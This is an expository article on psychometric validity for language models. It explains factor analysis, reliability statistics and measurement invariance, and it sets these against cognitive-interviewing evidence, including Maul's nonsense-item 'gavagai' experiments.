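# Factor analysis and cognitive interviewing as evidence that questionnaires measure traits in language models

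## Questionnaires, traits and the evidence that a score means something

In a personality questionnaire, respondents rate short statements about themselves (items) on a fixed scale, such as 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Psychologists combine the ratings into a score and treat it as a measure of a trait, a lasting disposition that causes both the answers and the person's behaviour in other situations. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review of the field, covers tests of values, morality, attitudes and opinions as well as personality.

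Some of these researchers run a factor analysis on the answers, which looks for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among items. If a model's answers to the items about sociability rise and fall together, the analysis returns a factor that researchers might call the model's extraversion. Critics reply that a factor shows only that answers vary together, and that before naming a trait, researchers must establish what each item means to the respondent. With people, survey researchers do this through cognitive interviewing, in which they ask respondents to think aloud about an item or to answer follow-up questions about how they understood it.

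The dispute matters in practice because people act on these scores. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) warns that misleading personality scores already affect how models are benchmarked, compared and governed. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 11 psychological inventories given to 22 models, and suggests that such profiles could help users choose an AI system to suit their own traits. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) raises a concern about liability, since a company can more easily shift blame onto its chatbot if the chatbot seems to have a personality. Gregory Serapio-García is much more optimistic about personality tests for models, but he agrees about the stakes. He said in St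 John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that there is no point in setting up rules if you don't know what you are measuring.

### From one answer to a trait

One prompt in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who blogs about salt water aquariums and is allergic to peanuts, and instructs the model to respond in a way that matches the description. Then comes the item, "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with five options from A (strongly disagree) to E (strongly agree). The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text and count the most probable letter as the answer, rather than asking the model to write a reply.

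Suppose the model answers D, "agree". A researcher codes the D as a 4, combines it with the answers to similar items into an extraversion score, and reports that the model is fairly extraverted. The D may reflect a lasting disposition of the model, but it may have other sources. The model may have continued the voice of the aquarium blogger, reproduced how people in its training text usually describe themselves, or simply favoured the letter D. A single answer cannot distinguish these possibilities, which is one reason questionnaires use many items and word some of them in the opposite direction.

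Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "Is outgoing, sociable", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "Is less active than other people", indicates less of it. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6. On an extraversion scale with two items of each kind, a respondent who gives the forward-keyed items 4 and the reverse-keyed items 2 has flipped scores of 4, 4, 4 and 4, which average to 4. A respondent who gives every item 4 has scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average to 3, the exact midpoint. Flipping keeps habitual agreement from inflating the score, but it also gives a respondent who ignored the items the same score as a moderately extraverted one.

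Most of the work on models uses the Big Five, a scheme that sorts personality into five broad dimensions: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions) and Openness to Experience. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, describe a current questionnaire for people with 60 items, twelve per dimension, half of them reverse-keyed. The usual first check on such a scale is internal consistency, or how strongly its items correlate with one another. Researchers mostly report it as Cronbach's alpha:

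α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more than that sum and alpha approaches 1. Alpha can be high even when the items correlate modestly. For example, twelve items with equal variances and an average correlation of .35 give an alpha of .87.

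In people, Soto and John found alphas of .83 to .90 for the five dimensions. They also had evidence from outside a single sitting. When students retook the test after eight weeks, their scores correlated .76 to .84 with their earlier ones, and ratings by people who knew the respondents correlated .42 to .69 with the respondents' ratings of themselves.

Some models match or beat the human alphas. Serapio-García and colleagues report averages in the mid to high .90s for a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model trained to follow instructions. The base version, without that training, had alphas between −.55 and .67. The value of a high alpha as evidence depends on the items used to calculate it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), alpha for Extraversion across the 25 models was .932 with the forward-keyed items alone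 and .167 with the full scale, because the models tended to agree with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

### What a trait would have to be

In the short workshop paper *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) collect six characteristics that many definitions of personality share and review the literature on language models for each. These definitions describe traits as internal factors that are stable over time and consistent across situations, distinguish individuals from one another, influence behaviour, and aptly summarise how someone behaves. They conclude that models fully meet none of the six.

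Some of these failures are clearer than others. On internal factors, several studies report acceptable internal consistency, while others find that answers change with the format of the test. There is little evidence on stability over time. Some researchers got similar scores when they repeated a test but did not report retest correlations, and Bojana Bodroža and colleagues found limited stability.

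The evidence on consistency across situations looks worse for the view that scores reflect traits. Many studies show that scores change with the prompt, an assigned personality and the conversation partner. Changes caused by rewording a question are stronger evidence against this view than changes caused by assigning a personality, because a model told to act shy is like an actor following a script, and a good performance doesn't show that the actor has no personality.

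The fourth characteristic requires models to differ. According to Zierahn and colleagues' review, most models instead share one flattering profile, high on Openness, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness and low on Neuroticism, with mixed results for Extraversion. The same group later tested 244 models for *Personality Without Persons?* and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Fedorinina and colleagues, however, found high neuroticism in almost all of their 22 models. They used Russian-language inventories and newer models, and either could explain the discrepancy. They also found that Big Five scores were very stable across repeated runs and different settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. This shows that the same prompt keeps getting much the same answers, but not what a different wording would do. They state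 that "personality" in their paper refers to patterns of questionnaire answers and that the profiles are not evidence of traits in the human sense, though the paper's title does not make this clear.

Evidence that questionnaire scores predict behaviour is mixed. Prompting a model to adopt a personality changes the posts and essays it writes and the risks it takes, but its scores do not consistently predict its honesty, social bias or tendency to flatter users. Zierahn and colleagues also point to items like "I leave my belongings around", which has no obvious application to a system without belongings. That objection concerns the wording written for humans. In their later study, the original Big Five items did not reach sufficient content validity, meaning relevance to the construct and coverage of it, but items adapted for language models could.

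### Five kinds of evidence

Test developers usually organise such findings using the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint document of three American professional associations that distinguishes five kinds of evidence about what a score means. Sühr and colleagues recommend it as a blueprint for AI evaluation. In the table, "construct" means the attribute that a questionnaire is meant to measure, whether or not the respondent has it.

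| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items are relevant to the construct and cover it | Expert ratings of items |
| Response process | Whether respondents reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes | Cognitive interviews, response times |
| Internal structure | Whether items relate to one another as the construct implies | Factor analysis, internal consistency |
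| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go together with behaviour and with other measures as theory predicts | Correlations with peer ratings, outcomes or other tests |
| Consequences | Whether use of the scores brings the intended benefits, and whether any harm comes from faults in the test | Follow-up of decisions based on scores |

Factor analysis and cognitive interviewing therefore provide different kinds of evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the framework, lists factor analysis and internal consistency as evidence of internal structure. Cognitive interviews provide evidence of response process, the steps a respondent takes from reading an item to answering it. Under the *Standards*, strong support for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need to support the other parts. Not every interpretation needs all five kinds of evidence, however.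 A school that only wants to know whether pupils can solve an equation may not care how they solve it. A claim about traits requires more, because it includes a claim about where the answers come from.

The study by Serapio-García and colleagues is among the most thorough attempts to validate a personality test for models. The researchers combined 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the response scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated .90 on average for the two best models and about zero for three base versions of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers also gave 11 other tests and found, for instance, that higher Agreeableness in the larger instruction-trained models was associated with lower aggression scores,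 as it is in people.

This is substantial evidence on relations to other variables, but nearly all of those variables are other questionnaires that the same model answered under the same prompts. The main exception is an experiment in which the prompted personality carried over into social media posts the model wrote. The study examined factor structure only in an exploratory analysis in an appendix, and it did not test response processes.

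### Two views of what makes a test valid

Whether that gap is serious depends partly on what "valid" means. In the *Standards*, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. A company might use an extraversion score to predict which model will write longer, chattier replies. If the prediction is accurate, the evidence supports that use, and the company doesn't have to decide whether the model has a trait.

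Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler but more demanding standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. Sühr and colleagues give an example that fits this view well, although they use it for their own argument. A heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. The number therefore cannot mean what it means for a patient, and a reading of zero would not show that the robot is dead.

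The causal view seems right for claims about traits, because a trait is by definition a cause of answers and behaviour. The use-based view can justify much practical work with questionnaire scores, but successfully predicting a model's chattiness from its score does not show that the model is extraverted.

Anyone who holds the causal view must also say what the cause belongs to. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a factor which explains differences between people need not be a cause within any one of them. With language models, it is not settled what counts as an individual. The alpha of .932 came from comparing 25 models, whereas Serapio-García's correlations came from comparing one model's responses to 1,250 prompts. A factor in Serapio-García's data would therefore describe how the simulated characters differ, and it could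 be real without being a trait of the model that plays them.

### Structure first or meaning first

Critics sometimes underrate the case for taking structure in the scores seriously. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item in a separate prompt, so a model could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones. Scores from two questionnaires with different origins still converged, more so in larger models and hardly at all in base models. This would be surprising if the questionnaire itself forced a pattern on any respondent. Something in the trained model must produce the regularity, which the researchers call "synthetic" personality to distinguish it from the human kind. A defender can add that psychologists used factor analysis to work out the Big Five before they had a full theory of how people answer items.

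Those psychologists, however, could assume that the people who wrote the items and the people who answered them shared a language and a way of life, so "I am the life of the party" meant roughly the same thing to both. Sühr and colleagues argue that a questionnaire is calibrated on a particular population, and that its scores lose their meaning outside that population until someone repeats the calibration. Some evidence supports this concern. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. In such answers, the word "introverted" does not have the effect that the scoring key assumes.

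The two camps disagree mostly about how many other processes could produce the same structure. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind language understanding help models emulate traits. If so, a model that has learned which descriptions of people go together might give well-ordered answers without having any underlying disposition. Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to face tests they could easily fail. Average scores close to the human average are a poor test, because a respondent who gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle of a balanced scale. A high alpha among forward-keyed items is also a poor test, because a habit of agreeing can produce it.

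## How factor analysis turns a table of answers into factors

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each respondent and one column for each item. It uses only the correlations between items, not the average answer to each. Two items correlate positively if respondents who score above average on one also tend to score above average on the other. Six items have 15 correlations between them, and the method has to account for all 15 with fewer than six factors.

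Suppose three items are about sociability ("is talkative", "is outgoing", "enjoys company") and three are about worry ("is tense", "worries a lot", "is easily upset"). Any two sociability items correlate .64, any two worry items correlate .64, and the sociability items do not correlate with the worry items at all. Most people would guess from this that the questionnaire picks up two things. The factor model states that guess as an equation:

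x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of one respondent's six answers, each expressed as its difference from the item's average. The list f holds the respondent's positions on the two factors. Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. A loading is the amount an answer changes when the respondent's position on the factor rises by one unit. ε (epsilon) is the part of each answer that the factors don't explain, including chance and anything peculiar to that item.

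As Borsboom and colleagues point out, this is an ordinary regression, except that nobody can observe the explanatory variable. Researchers therefore cannot test the equation on a single item. They can test it on several items together, because it implies that the items stop correlating once the factors are held constant. It also implies a particular set of correlations:

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ

Σ (sigma) is the table of variances and covariances among the items. If every item has a variance of 1, the covariances are correlations. Φ (phi) contains the correlations among the factors, and Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Θ (theta) has the unexplained variance of each item on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

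If every item in the example loads .8 on its own factor and 0 on the other, any two sociability items correlate .8 × .8 = .64. The factor explains .64 of each item's variance and leaves .36 unexplained. If the two factors are uncorrelated, sociability items don't correlate with worry items. If the factors correlate −.5, meaning that sociable respondents tend to worry less, each sociability item correlates .8 × (−.5) × .8 = −.32 with each worry item.

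Researchers have to work back from the correlations to the loadings, a step called extraction. A common method is to choose the loadings that minimize the total squared difference between the implied and observed correlations.

Some studies of language models, including *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, also use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA resembles factor analysis, but it computes weighted sums of the answers that retain as much of their variance as possible, including the variance peculiar to single items. In the example, it gives loadings of .87 instead of .8. More importantly, a component summarizes the answers and so cannot be their cause, whereas a factor represents a hypothesized cause.

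### How many factors

Most rules for choosing the number of factors use eigenvalues, which measure how much of the items' total variance each successive component accounts for. The six items in the example each have a variance of 1, so their total variance is 6. Two of the eigenvalues are 2.28 and the other four are .36. The oldest rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which correctly gives two factors here. According to van der Eijk and Rose (2015) in *Risky Business*, methodologists almost unanimously reject this rule, yet it remains the most widely used in social research.

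Parallel analysis is a better way to decide how many factors to keep. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real table, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. This guards against factors that arise by chance, but researchers often overrule the result. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, parallel analysis returned 19 factors. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, judged most of them to be small by-products of the method and kept five, after comparing solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation.

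Ease of interpretation is a weak criterion. Van der Eijk and Rose are "extremely sceptical" of it because researchers can make sense of almost any pattern. They cite a demonstration in which factors computed from random, unrelated variables were easy to interpret using the field's existing literature.

### Why the data do not fix the factors

The correlations do not determine what the factors are, even when the number of factors is fixed. The table shows two sets of loadings for the six items. The second comes from rotating the two factor axes by 45 degrees.

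| Items | Original factor 1 | Original factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three sociability items | .80 | 0 | .57 | .57 |
| Each of the three worry items | 0 | .80 | −.57 | .57 |

With the rotated loadings, the correlation between two sociability items is .57 × .57 + .57 × .57, which is again .64 apart from rounding. The correlation between a sociability item and a worry item is −.57 × .57 + .57 × .57 = 0. Every correlation is the same as before, so both solutions fit the data equally well. In general, replacing Λ with ΛT, where T is any rotation matrix, leaves the correlations unchanged, because TT′ is the identity matrix and so ΛTT′Λ′ = ΛΛ′. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit the data equally well.

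A researcher who saw the original loadings would name the factors sociability and worry. One who saw the rotated loadings might instead report one factor running from "worried and withdrawn" to "calm and sociable", and a second that raises the answers to all six items. The second factor might be emotional intensity or a habit of agreeing.

Researchers usually choose the rotation that comes closest to simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Varimax does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated, and oblimin lets them correlate. Preferring simple structure is a choice about which description is easiest to read, and it is a sensible convention if each item was written to reflect one thing.

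Such choices can greatly change the resulting factors. Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 language models 45 psychological questionnaires with 1,411 items in total, and found one dominant dimension that accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. This dimension, which they named the Pinocchio Axis, separated models that present themselves as having experiences from models that do not. A follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), reanalysed the same data, but kept two components and rotated them with varimax. One covered distress, loss of control and admitted flaws, and the other covered warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

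The rotation could not show that two dimensions describe the models better than one, but the follow-up has better evidence. The researchers wrote three versions of a new questionnaire that shared no sentences and gave them to 41 of the original models. Scores for the same dimension correlated .84 across versions, while scores for different dimensions correlated .27.

### Testing a structure stated in advance

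The procedure described so far is exploratory factor analysis (EFA), in which the researcher uses the data to decide how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the researcher specifies this structure in advance. For the six items, this means setting the loadings of the sociability items on the worry factor, and of the worry items on the sociability factor, to zero. The axes can then no longer be rotated, because rotating them would make these loadings nonzero.

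They also make the structure testable. Six items have 21 distinct variances and covariances. The researcher has to estimate six loadings, six unexplained variances and one correlation between the factors, 13 numbers in all. The remaining 8 are the degrees of freedom (df), the number of ways in which the data could contradict the structure. A statistic called chi-square (χ²) measures the total discrepancy between the implied and the observed table. In large samples even trivial discrepancies become statistically significant, so researchers also report fit indices:

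RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the values for a baseline model in which no items correlate. If χ² is smaller than df, the difference counts as zero. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. By a common rule of thumb, values below .05 are good and values above .10 are poor. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the baseline's misfit the proposed structure removes, and researchers usually want at least .90 or .95.

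A single factor fitted to all six items could account for the correlations within one group of three but not within the other. In a large sample, the CFI would be .50, because the single factor removes half the misfit, and the RMSEA would be about .37. Real cases are often less clear because the two indices measure different things. For the 25-model instrument, a flexible version of CFA gave a tolerable RMSEA of .072 but a very poor CFI of .646.

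Good fit shows only that the correlations are compatible with the proposed structure. Other structures may imply the same correlations. Borsboom and colleagues treat this as a case of underdetermination, the problem that many theories can explain any set of data.

### Comparing factors between groups

CFA can also test whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups, such as people and language models. For one item and one factor, Sühr and colleagues write the answer as X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ (xi) is the respondent's position on the trait, λ is the loading and α is the intercept, the expected answer when ξ is zero. Full measurement invariance requires that respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, regardless of group.

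Researchers test this condition in steps. Configural invariance requires only that the same items load on the same factors. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in answers in both groups. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose "is talkative" has the same loading for people and models, but models answer half a point higher than equally sociable people. The intercepts then differ, and the models' higher average on this item doesn't show that they are more sociable.

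Lin (2025) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that differences between the average scores of people and models can't be interpreted until researchers have shown scalar invariance. For answers in ordered categories, the usual requirement is threshold invariance, which means that respondents in both groups move from one answer option to the next at the same points on the trait. Researchers must also meet this requirement before concluding that one language model has more of the trait than another.

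A simpler way to compare groups is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the loadings of the items on a factor in one group, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the loadings in the other, then

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

where Σ here simply means "add up over all items". Researchers conventionally read a value of .95 or more as the same factor. The coefficient compares the pattern of the loadings and ignores their size. Loadings of .8, .8 and .8 in one group and .4, .4 and .4 in the other have a congruence of exactly 1, even though the factor explains 64% of each item's variance in one group and 16% in the other. High congruence is therefore compatible with a failure of metric invariance, and it has no bearing on the intercepts.

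### How often the method gets the number of factors wrong

Nobody knows the true number of factors in real data, so van der Eijk and Rose simulated data with a known number. They created 2,400 data sets, each with 2,000 respondents answering 5, 8 or 10 items on a five-point scale. One underlying dimension plus random error determined every answer, so the correct number of factors was always one.

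The error rate depended heavily on the number of items and on how respondents were spread along the dimension. With five items, parallel analysis found too many factors in at most 3% of the data sets. With ten items, it did so in 36% when respondents were normally distributed and in 43% when the distribution was skewed. The Kaiser criterion was wrong in up to 63%. Polychoric correlations, which estimate how the continuous attitudes behind the answer categories correlate, reduced parallel analysis's ten-item error rates to 5% and 16%, respectively. When respondents formed two separate clusters, neither rule ever found too many factors.

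The fit indices did much worse. The true one-factor structure failed the usual RMSEA cut-off in 78% to 100% of the confirmatory analyses, depending on the condition. In the exploratory analyses, the average RMSEA was .19 for the correct one-factor solution and .07 for the incorrect two-factor solution.

The main cause is the answer scale. If almost everyone agrees with one item and almost everyone disagrees with another, most answers pile up at opposite ends of the scale, and the correlation between them shrinks. Van der Eijk and Rose cite a case in which a true correlation of .75 appeared as .25. Items that lean the same way keep more of their correlation, so the analysis groups them into a factor that reflects only how popular they are.

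These percentages may not hold for personality questionnaires. The simulation covered only one-dimensional data, so it cannot show how often the method fails when there really are five factors. The simulated items were also unusually precise. When the same simulated respondents answered an item twice, their answers correlated between .72 and .92 on average, depending on the condition, which is higher than usual for single personality items answered by people. The fit improved slightly when the answers were noisier.

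Both conditions look unfavourable for language models, however. Researchers often average many runs, which removes noise, and models tend to accept flattering items and reject unflattering ones, which pushes answers to opposite ends of the scale. We should therefore expect spurious extra factors and poor fit even if a single disposition lies behind the answers. Van der Eijk and Rose add that factor analysis can return different structures for two populations that differ only in how they are spread along the same dimension. Failing to find the human factors in models is thus weaker evidence against a shared trait than it first appears.

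### What counts as a respondent

When people fill in a questionnaire, each row of the table holds one person's answers. With language models, researchers have to decide what a row represents, and their choice determines what a factor can mean. They can treat a model as an individual, or as a population from which each prompt draws a different respondent. Sühr and colleagues list this choice among the field's open problems.

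If each row is a different language model, a factor describes how the models differ. Plisiecki and colleagues traced such differences to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared 67 models before and after this stage. Scores on the warmth dimension rose in 62 of them, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The warmth and distress dimensions became separate only after post-training. The researchers conclude that the two dimensions are not fixed properties of language models and might look different under another training regime.

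Factor analysis cannot detect a disposition that all respondents share to the same degree. If every company trained its models to be equally warm, warmth would not vary between rows and there would be no warmth factor, even if each model were warm in every conversation.

The rows can instead be personas that a single model plays from descriptions, like the 1,250 simulated respondents of Serapio-García and colleagues. A factor then describes how the portrayals differ, which depends partly on the researcher's choice of descriptions. If most of the shy characters are also described as anxious, the answers about sociability and worry will correlate for that reason alone. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that characters simulated on the same model are not independent of one another, but adds that results can still generalise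 to that particular model if its settings and the way of choosing prompts stay similar. Generalising in this way is a reasonable aim for a study of how well a model plays characters, but is less useful for finding out what the model is like without a character.

The third option is to run one model repeatedly with the same prompt. This often fails at the outset. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* tried it without personas and found too little variation for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

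More variation would not necessarily help. If the researcher asks every item in a new conversation, the answer to one item has no influence on the answer to another, given the model and the prompt. Run 7 of "is talkative" is no more related to run 7 of "is outgoing" than to run 12 of "is outgoing". The expected correlation between the items across runs is therefore zero, so there is nothing for a factor to explain.

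If the model answers all the items in one conversation, its answers can correlate because it sees its earlier answers when it gives later ones. The same researchers created variation by fixing the first answer at each of the five options and then asking the other 59 items. Llama 2's answers showed two components. A factor from such data may describe how a model keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones, which depends on the conversation as much as on the model.

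### Differences between respondents and processes within them

Data on people support the argument of Borsboom and colleagues that a factor found by comparing people need not operate inside any one of them. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports on 101 young adults who each took nine tests of speed and memory on about 100 days. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, the pattern from which psychologists infer a general factor of intelligence. That factor was much less prominent when the researchers analysed how each person's scores varied from day to day, and the factor structure differed from one person to the next.

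Differences between people and changes within a person have different causes. Genes and schooling differ between people but hardly change from one day to the next, while tiredness or motivation can change daily. The relation between two variables can even reverse within a person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes data in which fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but correlated negatively within a small share of individuals, who were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

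Similarly, training data and post-training differ between language models but stay constant within one, while the prompt and conversation change with each use. A factor found across 25 models may therefore reflect differences in their training without showing what varies when one model moves from a coding task to a chat about a divorce.

Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the gap with a test question that 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence answer correctly. Each of these people might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the other 30% never. The usual factor analysis cannot distinguish these two cases. Local homogeneity is the assumption that the same statistical model holds within people as between them. It is untestable with people, because one would have to ask a person the same question many times and wipe their memory each time.

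It is easy to ask a language model the same question repeatedly, since each new conversation starts without memory of the last. Researchers can use the repeated answers to estimate how likely each model is to give each answer, then check whether models with the same factor score also have the same probabilities. This test suits models better than people, and a factor that passed it would be much more informative about individual models than one that only fitted the correlations across models.

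Researchers disagree about whether a factor can be called a cause if nothing inside individuals corresponds to it. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015, against Borsboom and colleagues, that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. Weinberger's requirement seems right for claims about the traits of a particular language model, because such claims are about why that model answers as it does, and a factor that only ranks models does not explain this.

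### Few models and many items

In studies that compare different models, the number of models also limits the rank of the correlation matrix. Contreras had 25 models and 240 items. After the analysis subtracts each item's average, the 25 rows contain at most 24 independent patterns of difference, so the matrix has a rank of at most 24. It contains 28,680 correlations between pairs of items, but at least 216 of its 240 eigenvalues are exactly zero. Adding more items would not raise the maximum rank.

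Such a table can appear to contain factors even if all the answers are random numbers. The total variance of 240 would then be spread over only 24 eigenvalues, which would average 10 and all pass the Kaiser criterion. Single correlations are also unreliable. With 25 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .20, so roughly 1,400 of the 28,680 correlations would lie beyond ±.40 by chance. Plisiecki and colleagues put the standard error at about .16 for their 41 models, so they chose items using a random half of the models, tested the resulting questionnaire on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

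Running a questionnaire fifteen times on each of 25 models gives 375 rows of answers but still only 25 respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's range of possible answers. But they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Treating them as if they were makes the sample look larger and the results more certain than they are, an error Lin calls pseudoreplication. The extra runs do give a more precise estimate of each model's average answer.

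With 240 items of pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is about 17 for 25 independent rows and about 3 for 375. A researcher who used parallel analysis and mistakenly counted every run as a respondent would therefore lower the threshold for accepting a factor from about 17 to about 3.

Contreras avoided this by giving each run a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted once, and by repeating the analysis on the 25 models' average answers. The five factors were almost unchanged, with congruences of at least .990. They also replicated between the first 15 runs and the last 15, with congruences of at least .957. Both comparisons involve the same 25 models, so they show that the factors do not depend on random variation between runs, but not that another 25 models would produce the same factors.

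The number of independent respondents may be smaller still, because the 25 models came from 17 developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. When Contreras left out each developer in turn, most factors changed little, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence of the factor he called Verbosity fell to .611. A larger sample only partly helps, since the 206 models that Plisiecki and colleagues later tested came from just 11 organisations.

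## What happened when people answered meaningless items

Factor analysis uses only the correlations between answers, so the calculation does not depend on what the items say. In 2017 the measurement researcher Andrew Maul published three experiments on how much this matters. He gave people items he had deliberately made impossible to understand, then ran the usual checks for a new questionnaire.

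Maul adapted the psychologist Carol Dweck's growth mindset scale. Four of its eight items state that people can change their intelligence, and the other four state that they can't. Maul replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", so that one item became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had invented the word for a thought experiment in which a linguist hears a stranger say it as a rabbit runs past and cannot be certain what it means.

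The results looked like those of a good questionnaire. Arias and colleagues (2020), who later repeated the experiment, report in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* that the answers of Maul's 400 respondents had an alpha of .91. Two factors, which correlated .42, accounted for 99% of the items' common variance. Scores correlated .41 with those on the original intelligence version, which many researchers would report as evidence that the test works. They also correlated .09 with both Agreeableness and Openness, though correlations that small explain less than 1% of the differences between people.

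Respondents could still have guessed a lot from the rest of each sentence, so Maul removed the remaining clues. In the second experiment, the items were the placeholder Latin that designers use to fill a page. In the third, each item was a number with no text after it. Alpha was .96 in both experiments, and the first factor accounted for 92% of the common variance in the second and 98% in the third. The Latin scale had eight items, so an alpha of .96 implies an average correlation of about .75 between items.

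Maul concludes that researchers should expect high reliability and a good fit to one factor from survey data by default, and should not treat them as evidence that a questionnaire measures a psychological attribute. He accepts that the usual checks sometimes expose a bad questionnaire, but argues that researchers can't rely on them. He wants researchers to define an attribute before they measure it, and to treat its existence as a hypothesis.

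The psychologist David Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, agrees about definitions but doubts that validation should always be an attempt to falsify a theory. He worries that arguments about whether an attribute exists would push aside the question of what a questionnaire is for. This is the use-based view of validity again, which suits scores that people use only for prediction better than it suits claims about traits.

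### Why nonsense items correlate

In *How to Measure Nothing*, Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) support most of Maul's recommendations but dispute his reading of the results. They doubt that scales produce good statistics by default. Researchers usually have to test, reword and discard items first, and many published scales turn out to have several factors.

They also point out that Maul's nonsense items were nearly interchangeable, and in the third experiment identical. Suppose each respondent replaces "gavagai" with some attribute, forms an opinion about whether people can change it, and gives that opinion eight times with small random variations. If the variance of the opinions is three times that of the random variations, any two items correlate at 3 / (3 + 1) = .75, which is enough for an alpha of .96. This holds even if one respondent was thinking of kindness and another of height.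 The psychologist Raymond Cattell called a scale that is reliable because it repeats one narrow question a "bloated specific".

Alternatively, respondents might have answered the first item at random and repeated that answer to seem consistent. Maul could have encouraged either approach by asking for gut reactions and telling people not to look up unfamiliar words. Both processes can produce the same correlations. If respondents supplied a meaning, the factor represents a real difference in how changeable they think their chosen attribute is, whereas if they repeated a random answer, it represents only that first choice.

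According to Rhemtulla and colleagues, psychometric methods assume that the item writers succeeded in writing items that measure something, and were never meant to detect when they failed. They would be much more worried by a clean factor from items picked at random from existing questionnaires than by one from meaningless items, because people who understand the random items have reasons to give different answers to them.

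Rhemtulla and colleagues defend factor analysis, but, starting from the causal view of validity, they distinguish the claim that some attribute causes the answers from the stronger claim that a particular attribute does. A clean factor might support the weaker claim, but a researcher who reports a language model's extraversion is making the stronger one. Rhemtulla and colleagues themselves recommend observing behaviour and finding out how respondents arrive at their answers.

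### Asking what "gavagai" meant

Rhemtulla and colleagues wondered what Maul's respondents had been thinking. Arias and colleagues asked 610 new respondents, all native English speakers raised in the United States. The respondents answered the gavagai items, then the same items about intelligence, and finally an open question about whether they had given "gavagai" any meaning and, if so, what.

The results for the whole sample resembled Maul's, with an alpha of .92 and a correlation of .54 with the intelligence scale. The forward-keyed items formed one factor and the reverse-keyed items another. A confirmatory model with these two factors fitted almost perfectly (CFI 1.00, RMSEA below .01), whereas a single-factor model fitted badly (CFI .61, RMSEA .23). Someone who saw only these statistics might have concluded that believing gavagai can change and believing it can't are two partly separate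 attitudes.

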